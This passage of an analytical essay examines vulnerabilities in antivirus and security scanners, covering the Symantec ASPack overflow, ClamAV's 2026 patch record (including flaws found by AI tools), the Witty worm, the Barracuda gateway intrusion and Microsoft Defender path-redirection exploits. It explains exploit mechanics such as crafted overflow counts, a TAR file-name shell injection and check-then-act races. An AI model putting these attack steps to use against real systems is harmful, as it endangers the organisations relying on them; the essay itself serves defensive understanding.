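The inequality leaves out this kind of harm because it assumes the scanner does not change p_t, the chance that an attack harms the unprotected target. A scanner that makes a browser or word processor easier to exploit raises that chance for every attack the scanner misses.

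### The Symantec ASPack flaw

Symantec's engine had dedicated unpackers for a few older versions of ASPack, a commercial packer. In 2016 Ormandy found that the unpacking code allocated memory based on one number in the file but copied data based on another (CVE-2016-2208).

A Windows program begins with headers that describe its layout. One field, SizeOfImage, gives the amount of memory the whole program will occupy when it runs. The program's contents come in sections, and each section has a field, SizeOfRawData, for the number of bytes it takes up in the file. Another field gives the section's position in memory. In a normal program every section fits inside the whole, and the unpacker relied on this:

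1. It reserved as many bytes as SizeOfImage specified.
2. It moved to the section's position within that memory.
3. It copied in the section's data without checking how much room was left.

Suppose SizeOfImage is 100, the section's position is 90 and its size is 130. The unpacker reserves bytes 0 to 99, then copies the section into bytes 90 to 219. The first 10 bytes fit in the reserved memory, and the other 120 overwrite whatever is stored after it. The attacker chose all three numbers and wrote the section's contents, and so controls both how far the copy runs and what it writes there.

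A single comparison would have prevented this, by checking that the section's position plus its size did not exceed SizeOfImage. Here the sum is 90 + 130 = 220, and SizeOfImage is 100. The programmer would also have had to make sure that the addition did not overflow and wrap around to zero, as in the mistake that Wheeler and Mehta had described eleven years earlier.

Symantec's product intercepted all file activity with a filter driver, a kernel component that every read and write passes through. A mail program writes a new message to the disk before anyone reads it, and a browser stores parts of a web page as it loads. Either action started a scan, which ran the unpacker, so an attacker only had to send an email or get somebody to follow a link. Telling employees not to open strange attachments would not have helped. Because the email required no action from the recipient, the attack could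 also have spread as a worm, with each compromised machine mailing the file to others.

Symantec's unpacker ran as root in an ordinary process on Linux and the Mac, but in the kernel on Windows. An ordinary process has its own memory, so an overflow in it damages only that process at first. Code in the kernel shares memory with the rest of the kernel, including the records that determine what each account may do. A clumsy attack there crashes the whole computer, and a skilled one gains control of the operating system. A sandbox cannot contain such a takeover, because the kernel enforces the sandbox.

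Symantec used the same core engine in all its antivirus products, including those for mail and document servers. According to *Google Found Disastrous Symantec and Norton Vulnerabilities* (Hackett, 2016), the flaws Ormandy reported that June exposed all 17 of its enterprise products and eight Norton products for consumers and small businesses. One repair to the shared engine could fix every product, but some could not update automatically, so their administrators had to install the repair themselves.

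Some antivirus products also use another company's engine. Koret called BitDefender's engine the most widely used, and products from F-Secure, G Data, Qihoo 360 and others included it. Their customers were therefore exposed to its flaws, and a company that runs two of these products may have less varied defences than it thinks.

Besides the ASPack flaw, Ormandy found an overflow in Symantec's code for reading PowerPoint files. The overflow worked only in the engine's most aggressive scanning mode. That mode was not the default, but certain PowerPoint content made the engine switch to it, so an attacker could turn it on with a crafted file.

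The engine also contained code from open-source libraries, including libmspack and unrar, which unpack Microsoft and RAR archives. Symantec had not updated this code for at least seven years. In that time, other people had published dozens of flaws that affected it, some with working attacks. An attacker could have tried these published flaws without auditing Symantec's engine. Symantec confirmed that it had fallen behind on updates.

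### How vendors responded

Sophos's response is the best documented, because Ormandy published a dated record of it. It began with a flaw in the Sophos updater, which ran as SYSTEM but loaded code from a folder that any user could write to. Sophos first estimated that the fix, a change to the folder's permissions, would take six months, and shortened this to two after Ormandy objected.

On 10 September 2012 Ormandy sent Sophos a draft describing the remaining flaws. Sophos confirmed them within three days, but then said it lacked the resources to fix them all in one release and asked Ormandy to choose the most serious. Meanwhile, simple fuzzing was producing hundreds more crashes. Ormandy cut a small part of the paper that worried Sophos and set 5 November as the latest publication date. Ormandy wrote in *multiple critical vulnerabilities in sophos products* (2012) that a working attack had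 existed since September.

By then Sophos had patched most of the flaws. Prince (2012), in *Security Researcher Finds Critical Flaws in Sophos Anti-Virus Engine*, reported that Sophos promised the remaining fixes for 28 November, had seen no attacks using the flaws, and thanked Ormandy for reporting them privately first. Ormandy judged that Sophos had good intentions but was "ill-equipped to handle the output of one co-operative security researcher", and that nobody should use its products on high-value networks.

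Vendors in later cases responded much faster. ESET released its fix three days after hearing of the emulation flaw. FireEye sent customers temporary protection within hours and a full fix within two days, and also lent Project Zero test equipment. Ormandy praised Kaspersky for record response times, though many of the dozens of reports were still open at the time. Symantec verified the 2016 flaws and issued updates, and Ormandy thanked its security team for resolving them quickly.

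This speed comes partly from how antivirus products update. ESET's signatures are themselves code that every customer downloads automatically, so the repair went out through the same channel as the flaw. But a quick repair helps only after someone has reported the flaw, and an attacker who finds one has no reason to report it.

Koret thought private reports let vendors off too lightly. He reported his findings to a few, such as Avast, which paid for reports, and ClamAV, which is open source, but he refused to audit large companies' products for free. In his view, earlier researchers, including Xue, had reported flaws responsibly for years without changing the industry. This view has some support. Symantec had a flaw in an unpacker in 2005 and again in 2016, and Trend Micro's 2005 flaw had already shown the danger of parsing files in the kernel. But withholding reports leaves customers exposed.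 Kaspersky enabled the missing address randomization after one of Koret's public talks, but BitDefender, by his account, did not.

### Microsoft's script interpreter and its sandbox

Koret's main technical advice was to have a process with root or SYSTEM privileges only fetch a file's contents and leave the parsing to a process with few privileges. In 2014 he knew of only three products that ran dangerous code in an emulator, virtual machine or sandbox. Comodo's product sandboxed its scanning processes on Windows but not on Linux. A year later Ormandy made the same recommendation to Kaspersky and the rest of the industry, pointing out that Google's browser sandbox was open source and free to use.

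In May 2017 Ormandy and Silvanovich found a flaw, CVE-2017-0290, in the antivirus engine that came with Windows. Microsoft's engine had its own JavaScript interpreter to observe what suspicious scripts did, and the interpreter ran as SYSTEM without a sandbox. One of its built-in functions treated the message from an error as text without checking its type. A script could supply something else, such as a number, and make the engine misread its own memory. As with Symantec, an email or a web page was enough to trigger the scan. Microsoft released a fix within days.

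The sandbox that Microsoft introduced in 2018 closely matches Koret's advice and would confine an attacker who exploited a flaw of this kind. The components that intercept and disinfect files remain outside the sandbox, and flaws in them can still give an attacker SYSTEM privileges.

The larger gap is that the sandbox is off by default. Unless an administrator turns it on, the privileged process still parses the attacker's file, as it did in 2017, and a similar flaw would have similar consequences.

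### Whether attackers use such flaws

An audit that includes a working attack proves that a flaw exists and that an outsider can reach it in the tested version and settings, but not that anyone has used it. Ormandy cited a leaked price list as strong evidence of an active black market in antivirus exploits. TechCentral.ie's *Critical flaw in ESET products demonstrates spy group interest in AV* mentions a report that British and American intelligence agencies had reverse engineered antivirus products in search of flaws. Both suggest that skilled attackers were interested, but they don't show how often those attackers succeeded.

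Sophos saw no attacks in 2012, but this is also weak evidence. Ormandy pointed out that a takeover of ESET's scanner would leave no visible sign, because scanners normally read files. Xue cites one administrator's account of attackers who took over a mail server through its antivirus software and were discovered only because an unusual amount of data was leaving the network.

Such attacks might be rare because an exploit for one engine works only against products that use it. A criminal who wants as many victims as possible may do better with a flaw in a common browser, or with an attachment that people open. But an attacker targeting one organisation can find out which scanner it uses. If this reasoning is right, the average p_s over all attacks may be tiny, while p_s is much higher for an organisation with determined enemies.

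The audits also do not show whether the products were typical. Researchers chose products that were popular, available or likely to be weak, and an audit that finds nothing seldom becomes a conference talk. Koret's audit comes closest to a survey, since he began with every engine he could find that had a Linux version. However, he gave the total of 19 from memory, and he did not test other kinds of software the same way for comparison. He concluded that antivirus software is "as vulnerable to attacks as any other application". The same level of vulnerability is more serious in antivirus software, because few other applications open every file that arrives, and even fewer do so with SYSTEM privileges.

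## The patch record of the open-source scanner ClamAV

A patch history, unlike an audit, records flaws found by many people over many years. ClamAV's patch history is easy to study because the source code is public and the developers at Cisco publish notes with every release, which usually give the age of each flaw and who found it.

### A PDF flaw that needed unusual settings

In June 2025 ClamAV (2025) fixed an overflow in its PDF parser, listed as CVE-2025-20260 in a public catalogue of flaws. The flaw was older than version 1.0.0, but no file could trigger it until that version let the engine reserve more memory based on numbers in the file. Even then, an attacker could reach it only if the administrator had raised the file-size limit to at least 1,024 megabytes and the limit on total data scanned to at least 1,025 megabytes. The default limit on total data is 400 megabytes, so a standard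 installation was not vulnerable to this flaw. Administrators who raised the limits so that large files would be scanned may have exposed the parser.

The same release fixed a bug in code that ClamAV had copied from the LZMA SDK, a public compression library. The library's developers had already fixed the bug in version 18.03, but ClamAV kept a modified copy and had not applied the fix. Symantec's engine had the same problem with its open-source components.

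### Four releases in 2026

The notes that ClamAV (2026) published for its four security releases of 2026 list 26 CVE numbers: one from March, seven from July, eight from August and ten from November. This count excludes one for an outside library that ClamAV updated in July. The table combines the notes with the credits in Cisco's advisories, using semicolons to separate people or teams credited separately. In an integer overflow, a number wraps round to zero, as in the audits; in an underflow, it drops below zero and becomes enormous. ClamAV dates some flaws by year and others by version. Its version numbers went from 0.71 up to 0.105, then to 1.0 and on to 1.5.

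| Release | CVE | Format | Error | Present since | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 2026-20031 | HTML | Bad error handling when splitting text; crash | 1.1.0 | Cisco's internal testing |
| 1 July | 2026-20213 | ASPack (packer) | Integer overflow; write past reserved memory | 2007 | Trail of Bits with Anthropic; Calif.io with Claude; Atuin |
| 1 July | 2026-20214 | FSG (packer) | Integer underflow; write past an array | 2004 | Trail of Bits with Anthropic |
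| 1 July | 2026-20215 | 7z (archive) | Integer overflow; write past reserved memory | 2009 | Trail of Bits with Anthropic; Niv Moshe |
| 1 July | 2026-20216 | InstallShield (installer) | Extraction beyond the limit; full disk | 2009 | Mizu |
| 1 July | 2026-20217 | PESpin (packer) | Release of the wrong memory; crash | 2005 | Atuin |
| 1 July | 2026-20243 | ALZ (archive) | Bad size handling; crash or skipped limits | 1.4.0 | Yazdan Soltani; GetResponse |
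| 1 July | 2026-20244 | DMG (Mac disk image) | Bad size check; crash on 32-bit systems | 0.98.1 | Stanley John Tobias |
| 7 August | 2026-20337 | ZIP | Miscounted capacity; write past reserved memory | 1.5.0 | Kevin Stubbings |
| 7 August | 2026-20338 | ZIP | Release of the wrong memory | 1.5.0 | Daggolu Rakesh; Yazdan Soltani |
| 7 August | 2026-20339 | PESpin (packer) | Integer overflow; write past reserved memory | 0.90 | Feng Xue; Yazdan Soltani |
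| 7 August | 2026-20345 | GPT (disk layout) | Wrong index; read or write past an entry | 0.98.2 | Atuin |
| 7 August | 2026-20346 | PDF | Integer underflow; crash | Not given | Tristan Madani |
| 7 August | 2026-20347 | Mach-O (Mac program) | Integer overflow; crash | Not given | Tristan Madani |
| 7 August | 2026-20348 | XAR (archive) | Excessive memory use or exceeded limits | 0.98.1 | leduckhuong |
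| 7 August | 2025-8088 | RAR | Extraction outside the temporary folder on Windows | 0.101.0 | Yazdan Soltani |
| 18 November | 2026-76411 | Web addresses in email | Wrong length; write past reserved memory | 0.94 | Feng Xue |
| 18 November | 2026-76414 | CHM (Windows help) | Endless loop | 0.100.0 | Nebula Security |
| 18 November | 2026-76415 | yC (packer) | Integer underflow; read past reserved memory | 0.96 | Nebula Security |
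| 18 November | 2026-76416 | InstallShield | Unchecked counts; scan that does not finish | 0.96 | Nebula Security |
| 18 November | 2026-76417 | OLE2 (older Office files) | Too much nesting; memory exhausted | 0.71 | Nebula Security |
| 18 November | 2026-76421 | CHM | Unchecked offset; write past reserved memory | 0.80 | Feng Xue and XGPT of ThreatBook |
| 18 November | 2026-76422 | Log messages | Attacker's text used as a template | 0.105.0 | Feng Xue |
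| 18 November | 2026-76430 | UPX (packer) | Unlimited output; write past reserved memory | 0.94.1 | Feng Xue; Nicola Ruaro |
| 18 November | 2026-76515 | OLE2 | Excessive processor use | 0.98.1 | Disproof AI Lab, University of Sydney |
| 18 November | 2026-76516 | XAR | Late check of limits; full disk | 0.98 | DieHardMan 300 |

Nine of the 26 flaws let a file make the engine write outside the memory meant for the data. Most of the takeovers in the audits began with this kind of write. Many of the other flaws only crash the scanner or use up its time or storage.

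Six of the flaws are in the unpackers for five of the ten packers that ClamAV can undo. One of them had been in the PESpin unpacker since 2005. When cleaning up after a file, the unpacker could try to free memory it had never allocated, because the addresses pointed into the scanned file itself. ClamAV fixed that flaw in July and a different PESpin flaw in August. Ormandy had exploited the ASPack unpacker in Symantec's engine ten years earlier.

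### What AI systems found

The credits name an AI system or an AI company for five of the flaws, all fixed in July and August. Three came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic. It found them by reading the source code, and Anthropic had not yet triggered any of them with an actual file when it wrote its reports. Trail of Bits, a security firm, confirmed that they were real and passed them on. Anthropic's *Integer overflow in 7z SubStreams count leading to heap buffer overflow* (2026) gives the dates, which are the same for all three:

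- On 29 March 2026, Anthropic recorded the findings.
- On 9 April, Trail of Bits sent them to ClamAV's developers.
- On 7 May, the developers acknowledged the reports and patched the code.
- On 20 July, Anthropic published the reports.

Users got the fixes in the 1 July release, almost three months after the developers received the reports and eight weeks after the patch.

Atuin, an automated flaw-finding system from the Chinese company Tencent, found the 2005 PESpin bug and the error in reading disk layouts. According to Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Tencent Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym*, Atuin solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks (84.0 per cent) on a benchmark of security flaws when it ran on GLM-5.1, a model from Zhipu. Zhipu reported 68.7 per cent for the same model with a different set of tools, so the software around a model can matter a good deal.

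Cisco also credits Atuin with the ASPack flaw, along with Trail of Bits and Calif.io, which used Claude. AI probably helped find more than five of the flaws. The names XGPT and Disproof AI Lab suggest that it helped find two more, and other finders may have used it without saying so.

### A 7z archive that makes a count wrap round

A small mistake was enough to cause the 7z flaw. A 7z archive groups its files into blocks, which the format calls folders, and records the number of files in each. The parser adds up these numbers, reserves eight bytes for each file's size, and then copies the sizes from the archive. ClamAV took its parser from the LZMA SDK. In Chromium's copy of the same library, the total is a 32-bit number, so it wraps around to zero at 4,294,967,296.

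Suppose an attacker writes an archive with three folders and gives their file counts as 2,000,000,000, 2,000,000,000 and 294,967,306.

1. The true total is 4,294,967,306, but the parser stores 10.
2. It reserves 10 × 8 = 80 bytes.
3. It then goes through the folders using the original counts, so it expects two billion sizes from the first folder alone.
4. If the archive supplies 1,000 sizes, the parser writes 8,000 bytes into a space of 80 before it runs out of data.

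The attacker decides how far the parser writes and what it writes there. Checking each addition for overflow would prevent this.

In 2016 Cisco Talos, the group that develops ClamAV, found the same mistake at the same step in libarchive, another library that reads 7z files. Libarchive allowed at most 100,000,000 files per folder, so an attack on it needed at least 43 folders. ClamAV's own parser had contained the mistake since 2009. According to ClamAV's code history, as of August 2025 nobody had changed the affected file since April 2016, two months before Talos published the libarchive flaw.

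Anthropic's *Unsigned integer underflow in FSG unpacker section loop* (2026) traces an even simpler flaw to a loop that runs up to the number of sections minus one. If a program has no sections, the subtraction gives 4,294,967,295 instead of −1, and the loop runs past the end of the array.

### Crashes and code execution

None of this proves that a file could have taken over ClamAV. In its July advisory, Cisco said it had found no evidence that an attacker could run code through the flaws covered there. It said memory protections usually prevent this on modern 64-bit systems, but old 32-bit versions of Windows are at greater risk, and attackers have used similar flaws on Windows to run code. Cisco knew of no malicious use of the July or August flaws. Arghire's *Cisco Warns of High-Severity ClamAV Vulnerabilities With Public PoC* reported that demonstration code was available for two of the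 August flaws, both in the ZIP parser, but Cisco describes the effect of both as a crash.

Severity scores can hide this difference. The 2025 PDF flaw is scored 9.8 out of 10 in OSV's *CVE-2025-20260* (2025), on the assumption that an attacker could read and change data. Yet the official description in Debian's *CVE-2025-20260* calls code execution "unproven" and a crash the likely result. Cisco scored the July flaws at 7.5 or lower, assuming they cause only loss of service. Some of those flaws also overwrite memory, so much of the gap in scores comes from the scorers' assumptions.

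A crash can still help an attacker, because ClamAV's on-access scanner fails open, so if one file crashes it, another may get through unscanned.

### The same flaws with different privilege

Cisco sells Secure Endpoint, a security product for companies' computers that includes ClamAV. Cisco's July advisory rates the same flaws High (7.5) on Windows and Medium (5.3) on Linux and the Mac, because the scanning process has high privilege on Windows and less on the other two. A crafted file may make a Windows computer unresponsive until somebody restarts it, whereas on Linux or the Mac it stops only the scanner and leaves the rest of the system stable. Cisco made the same distinction for the August flaws, and gHale (2026) reported in *Cisco Fixes Antimalware Toolkit* that it did so again for the November flaws.

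This is close to a controlled comparison, because the same faulty code in the same product reads the same file. Privilege doesn't change the chance that a flaw exists, but it increases the damage, which corresponds to a higher L_s in the earlier inequality. However, the ratings are Cisco's judgements, and the three operating systems differ in other ways. Privilege also doesn't always raise the rating. Cisco rated the March flaw Medium on all three systems because the crash left even Windows stable. The scores also don't cover takeovers, where privilege would presumably make a much larger difference.

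### Rewriting part of the engine in Rust

ClamAV's developers have written some newer parts of the engine in Rust, a language that prevents most memory corruption by checking how a program uses memory. Most of the old parsers, including the code with the ASPack, FSG and 7z flaws, are still in C. The Rust and C code therefore have to exchange data inside one process, and CVE-2026-76422 arose at the boundary between them.

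ClamAV's Rust code passed complete log messages to a C printing function that takes a template and values to fill it with. The function used each message as the template, in which "%s" means "insert the next piece of text here". If text containing "%s" from an attacker's file reached the log, the function would use whatever was in memory in place of the missing value. This could crash the scanner, or leak or corrupt its memory. The fix makes C treat the message as plain data. According to gHale, the attack works only if the administrator has turned on debug logging.

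Rust could not prevent this because its checks stop where the C code begins. The November release also fixed a smaller error of the same sort. Rust code closed a file that still belonged to the C code that had called it, so the engine closed the file twice. A partial rewrite removes flaws from the parts it replaces but adds connections between old and new code that programmers have to check by hand.

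Rust also does not guarantee that a scan will finish. In March ClamAV updated a Rust image library because some JPEG files could send it into an endless loop. The ALZ flaw could make the parser "panic", Rust's term for stopping when something goes wrong. (Cisco's advisory describes this flaw as an out-of-bounds write, which does not fit ClamAV's account.) Stopping is still much better than letting a file overwrite memory. If the nine faulty writes had been in ordinary Rust code, most would probably have ended in a crash or an error message.

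### Worse code or a better search

The ages of the flaws suggest that the rise from one in March to ten in November does not mean ClamAV is getting worse. At least 20 of the 26 were in the code before version 1.0, and some had been there for more than twenty years. Newer work added a few. The two ZIP flaws exist only in version 1.5, for which the developers had reworked the ZIP code. According to a note in ClamAV's code, this work also caused an endless loop, which they fixed before the final release.

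Researchers had already looked for bugs in ClamAV by fuzzing it. Foxglove Security's *Finding pearls; fuzzing ClamAV* (2016) describes a small program built to fuzz the engine faster than its normal scanning tool allowed. A later report by mmmds, *Fuzzing ClamAV with real malware samples*, lists ten bugs. But fuzzing is poorly suited to finding a flaw like the one in the 7z parser, because random changes to a file will rarely produce counts that add up to slightly more than four billion. A human or machine reading the code can notice that nothing checks the sum.

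Cisco's new disclosure policy probably explains little of the rise at ClamAV, because it left the rules for open-source components unchanged. Axios' *Cisco revamps vulnerability disclosures for the AI era* (2026) reports that Cisco moved from monthly to twice-monthly disclosures in July because AI had sped up the discovery of bugs. Under the new policy, low-risk flaws generally no longer get their own advisories.

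Nobody knows how many flaws remain. Separate finders reported the same flaw in six of the 26 cases, which might suggest that few are left. But the InstallShield, PESpin and XAR parsers each needed repairs in two releases, so finding one flaw in a parser did not lead people to all the others.

### Whether this helps defenders

If three teams with AI tools can find the same ASPack flaw, an attacker with similar tools could probably find it too. Defenders benefit only if developers release patches and users install them before attackers exploit the flaws.

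ClamAV's developers took four weeks to patch Anthropic's three findings, but they have Cisco's backing. Across all the open-source projects it has searched, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws by 2 November and knew of patches for 629, about 12 per cent. It had sent 3,225 of the reported flaws to developers without an independent check. Anthropic had not yet reported other findings, and it names human review as the slowest step. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, so false reports were probably not the main obstacle. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and does not have to prepare careful reports.

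Cisco favours giving defenders access to powerful models first, according to FedTech's *Government Can Coordinate a New Vulnerability Response Model* (2026). This could work well for an old engine, since each repair permanently removes a flaw that may have been there for decades. But finding flaws sooner does not get the fixes installed faster. Cisco's *A New Operating Model for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) puts the median time to patch a critical flaw at 43 days, and the time from disclosure to a working attack at hours. Cisco sells replacements for old equipment, so it has an interest in stressing this gap, but its own Secure Endpoint had one in August. When Cisco published its advisory on that month's seven flaws, the repaired ClamAV was already out and demonstration code existed for two of the flaws, but Secure Endpoint customers were still waiting for a fixed version.

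## Break-ins through security products

The audits and ClamAV's patch history include no well-documented attacks, but investigators have documented several on other security products. In 2004 a worm spread through a firewall's parser and damaged thousands of computers. From 2022 spies used an email scanner to read the mail that passed through it. In 2026 intruders who already had limited access to Windows computers tried to use Microsoft Defender to gain full control of them.

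### The Witty worm of March 2004

Internet Security Systems (ISS) sold the BlackICE firewall and the RealSecure intrusion detection system, which Ptacek and Newsham had tested six years earlier. Both contained a module that parsed network traffic to look for attacks. One of its parsers handled ICQ, a chat service. A port number normally indicates which program sent a packet or should receive it, and this parser treated any packet from port 4000 as a reply from an ICQ server. An attacker could therefore reach the parser even on a computer where nobody used ICQ, and a malformed packet could overflow its memory.

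Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, reconstructed the attack at CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego. The security company eEye found the flaw on 8 March. It announced the flaw together with ISS on 18 March, and ISS offered repaired versions. The worm appeared the next evening. Its code took up only 637 bytes, so a single packet could carry all of it, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. Each infected computer then did the following:

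1. It sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random internet addresses.
2. It picked a random place on its own hard disk and overwrote 65 kilobytes there with data from the ISS module.
3. It went back to the first step, and continued until somebody restarted it or the damage crashed it.

CAIDA could watch this because it monitored about 1/256 of all internet addresses, almost none of which had a computer behind them. A worm that picks addresses at random sends about one packet in 256 to a range of that size. CAIDA saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds and 160 after thirty. The worm peaked after about 45 minutes, when it had infected most of the vulnerable machines and was sending more than 11 million packets a second. At that rate, it could send one packet to every internet address in about six and a half minutes. Within twelve hours, half of the infected machines had stopped sending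 packets, which Shannon and Moore attribute mainly to the damage the worm had done to them.

Shannon and Moore estimated that Witty infected at most 12,000 machines. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the antivirus company F-Secure's blog, thought this too low. He reasoned that the worm damaged many machines before they had sent much traffic, and that others sat behind a second firewall that may have hidden them from CAIDA.

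Either figure is small for a worm. SQL Slammer had infected at least 75,000 computers a year earlier. Witty's author attacked a scanner even though few people used it, and the worm reached nearly all of them in under an hour.

#### Why it started so fast

Shannon and Moore argued that a single infected machine choosing addresses at random could not have infected 110 others in ten seconds. They concluded that the worm's author had started with a list of vulnerable machines or had broken into a group of them beforehand.

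Errata Security (2014) disputed this. Some ISS products were sensors that read all traffic to a range of addresses. A packet to any address in the range would infect the sensor, even if no computer used that address. A sensor watching 65,536 addresses is 65,536 times as likely to receive a random packet as a computer with one address. The US military had many such sensors on fast connections, and they could have infected one another within a second.

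The worm's packets provide a test of the two explanations. Witty padded each packet to a random length with whatever was in the infected computer's memory, and later copies carried some of that padding along. If the worm's author had started from a list of a hundred machines, there should be about a hundred different patterns of padding. Errata Security found two, both from machines in an address range assigned to a US Army base. This is better evidence than the worm's speed, which either explanation can account for.

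If Errata Security is right, the more traffic a scanner reads, the more likely it is to be attacked. An attacker can compromise a sensor with a packet addressed to another machine, whereas an ordinary computer has to receive the packet itself.

Shannon and Moore instead concluded that relying on users to install patches had failed, and that vendors should put more effort into preventing flaws. The victims had installed security software, about as much as anyone can ask of ordinary users, and they had one day to update it.

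### Barracuda's email gateways, 2022 to 2023

Barracuda's Email Security Gateway is a device that receives and scans an organisation's mail. On 19 May 2023 Barracuda discovered intruders in some of its customers' gateways. It called in the security firm Mandiant, which traced the attacks back to at least 10 October 2022, more than seven months earlier. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) attributes the attacks with high confidence to a group spying on behalf of China.

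#### How a file name became a command

The attackers sent emails with an attached TAR archive, a format that bundles several files into one. The gateway unpacked such archives to scan their contents:

1. It ran a standard program, also called tar, to list the names of the files in the archive.
2. For each name, it wrote out a line of text that told tar to extract that file, with the name between single quotation marks.
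3. It passed the line to the shell, the part of the system that carries out typed commands.

The gateway put the name in quotation marks so that the shell would treat it as plain text. The attackers chose a name that began with a quotation mark, which closed the gateway's opening mark, so the shell read the rest of the name as part of the command. The name then contained a command between backticks, which the shell runs before the rest of the line. That command connected the gateway to the attackers' server, from which they could type further commands.

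The archives that Mandiant recovered each held five files. Only the first file's name mattered, and the files contained random text. Early attachments had names ending in ".tar". Later ones ended in ".jpg" or ".dat", but the gateway still unpacked them, so it evidently did not rely on the name to recognise a file's type, just as ClamAV does not.

The faulty code was written in Perl, which already manages memory automatically, so rewriting it in a memory-safe language would not have fixed the flaw. The same was true of FireEye's Java tool. Passing the file name directly to tar, without a shell, is a reliable fix.

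The security company Rapid7 bought a second-hand gateway and found the flaw easy to exploit. The affected code came from amavisd-new, an open-source program that connects mail servers to virus scanners. A comment in Barracuda's copy records a switch from a Perl library to the tar program, and the public versions that Rapid7 checked do not contain the dangerous line. Barracuda therefore seems to have introduced the flaw when it changed the copied code, whereas Symantec and ClamAV had run into trouble by failing to update theirs.

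#### Emails that looked like spam

The emails had generic subjects and bad grammar, and some contained unfilled placeholders. Larsen and colleagues think the attackers probably wanted the emails to look like ordinary spam, so that a filter would flag them or an analyst would not look closely.

Most attacks by email fail if the message goes to a spam folder, because somebody has to open it. The attack on Barracuda's email gateway worked during the scan. According to the FBI's *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023), the gateway only had to receive the email. If it then put the message in a spam folder, the attack had already succeeded and the evidence was hidden from the recipient. Anyone judging the scanner by its log of blocked messages would have counted this as a success.

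#### What the attackers took

Almost a third of the victims Mandiant identified were government agencies. On some gateways the attackers ran scripts that searched the stored mail for particular people and organisations, including foreign ministries in Southeast Asia, and trade offices and academics in Taiwan and Hong Kong. In a few cases they then explored the network behind the gateway. They also sent emails from captured gateways to attack others.

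Barracuda's scanner ran with limited privileges. Rapid7's exploit gained access to an account called scana, which could use some administrator functions to read and write protected files. But the attackers installed a kernel component on some gateways, so they evidently got from that account to root access. Stricter limits on the account might have prevented this and made it harder for the attackers to hide. Those limits would have done less to prevent the theft of mail, because a mail scanner has to read everyone's messages. Least privilege can reduce L_s, the loss from a takeover in the earlier inequality, but not below the value of the data that the scanner inspects.

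#### Why owners had to replace the devices

Barracuda began sending out patches on 21 May, two days after it discovered the attacks. The attackers responded between 22 and 24 May by altering their malware so that it would survive and stepping up operations against victims in at least 16 countries.

By then the attackers had several ways to stay on a gateway. They had disguised their programs as Barracuda's own and arranged for them to restart with the device. Their kernel component could hide running programs from anyone who listed them. They had also inserted code into the modules that process incoming mail. One altered module looked for encrypted text in a particular header of each email and ran it as a command, so the attackers could control the gateway by email.

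A patch closes the vulnerability that an intruder used, but it does not remove the intruder. To clean a device, its owner has to find every change the intruder made, and the intruder may control the programs that would list those changes. Barracuda therefore told affected customers to replace their gateways regardless of which patches they had installed. In August the FBI went further, calling the patches ineffective, saying that it was still seeing intrusions, and urging customers to remove all the gateways. It also advised them to check the logs of the surrounding network for signs of the attackers, since a scan of the gateway alone could miss them.

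### Microsoft Defender in 2026

An antivirus engine also deletes, moves and restores files, and an attacker may be able to exploit this even if every parser is sound. In a check-then-act race, an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. With files, the weak point is usually the path, which gives a file's location as a series of folders. Windows lets ordinary users redirect a folder of their own to another folder, so the same path can lead to a different file by the time the program acts.

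Suppose an attacker is running a program under the account of an employee, Ann. Ann's account cannot write to the Windows system folder, but Defender, which runs as SYSTEM, can.

1. The program puts a file that Defender will flag in one of Ann's folders.
2. Defender examines the file and prepares to put a version of it back at the same path.
3. Before Defender does so, the program turns Ann's folder into a redirect to the system folder.
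4. Defender follows the path and writes the file into the system folder.
5. The program gets Windows to run the new file as SYSTEM.

Ann's account never had permission to do this. The attacker used Defender's permission by changing where a path pointed after Defender had checked it. An engine can avoid the problem by keeping an open handle to the folder it checked instead of looking up the path again, or by doing the work with Ann's privileges.

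Normally such a gap lasts a tiny fraction of a second, and an attacker may need many attempts to hit it. According to the security company Huntress, the 2026 exploits removed that difficulty by using a Windows file lock that makes another program wait when it tries to open a file. While Defender waited, the attacker had time to change the path.

#### BlueHammer, RedSun and UnDefend

Someone using the name Nightmare-Eclipse published BlueHammer on 2 April 2026, and RedSun and UnDefend soon after, to protest how Microsoft handled vulnerability reports.

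RedSun works much like the example with Ann. BlueHammer makes Defender read a protected file instead of writing one. It has Defender load a signature update, then redirects Defender from the update file to a copy of the Windows password database. Defender copies the database to a place where the exploit can open it, and the exploit extracts enough to log in as an administrator and become SYSTEM.

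UnDefend watches for new signature files and locks them before Defender can load them, so Defender falls behind on new malware. The program gains no privileges, and its effect ends when it stops running.

Attackers used all three tools within weeks. According to The Hacker News (2026), Huntress saw BlueHammer in use from 10 April, and RedSun and UnDefend on 16 April. In the intrusion that Huntress describes in detail, the attackers had probably entered through a compromised remote-access account and were typing commands by hand. None of the tools appears to have worked for them. Defender quarantined BlueHammer, and the attackers did not seem to know how to use UnDefend.

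A 3 July update to SOCRadar's *BlueHammer, RedSun, and UnDefend* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had flagged BlueHammer as used in ransomware campaigns, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Microsoft had patched BlueHammer in April, so some of those victims may not have had the fix.

#### Three exploits for the same engine

The next exploits, RoguePlanet and ShieldBreak, targeted the Malware Protection Engine, the component of Defender that scans and cleans files. According to Malwarebytes' *ShieldBreak bypasses Microsoft's patch for earlier Defender flaw* (2026), Microsoft acknowledged RoguePlanet on 16 June and patched it on 8 July. ShieldBreak bypassed that patch in August. Ofonagoro's *Microsoft Confirms ShieldBreak Defender Flaw* (2026) reported that an exploit was public while Microsoft was still working on a fix. Microsoft released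 the fix on 3 September.

ShieldCrash followed five days later. According to CrowdStrike's *September 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026), Nightmare-Eclipse published it about two hours after Microsoft's monthly patches and claimed that the ShieldBreak fix was incomplete. CrowdStrike was still checking the claim but noted that earlier ones had proved accurate. It says the exploit reads files as SYSTEM and might be developed into full control, whereas *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (Arghire, 2026) reports that it already gives full SYSTEM privileges.

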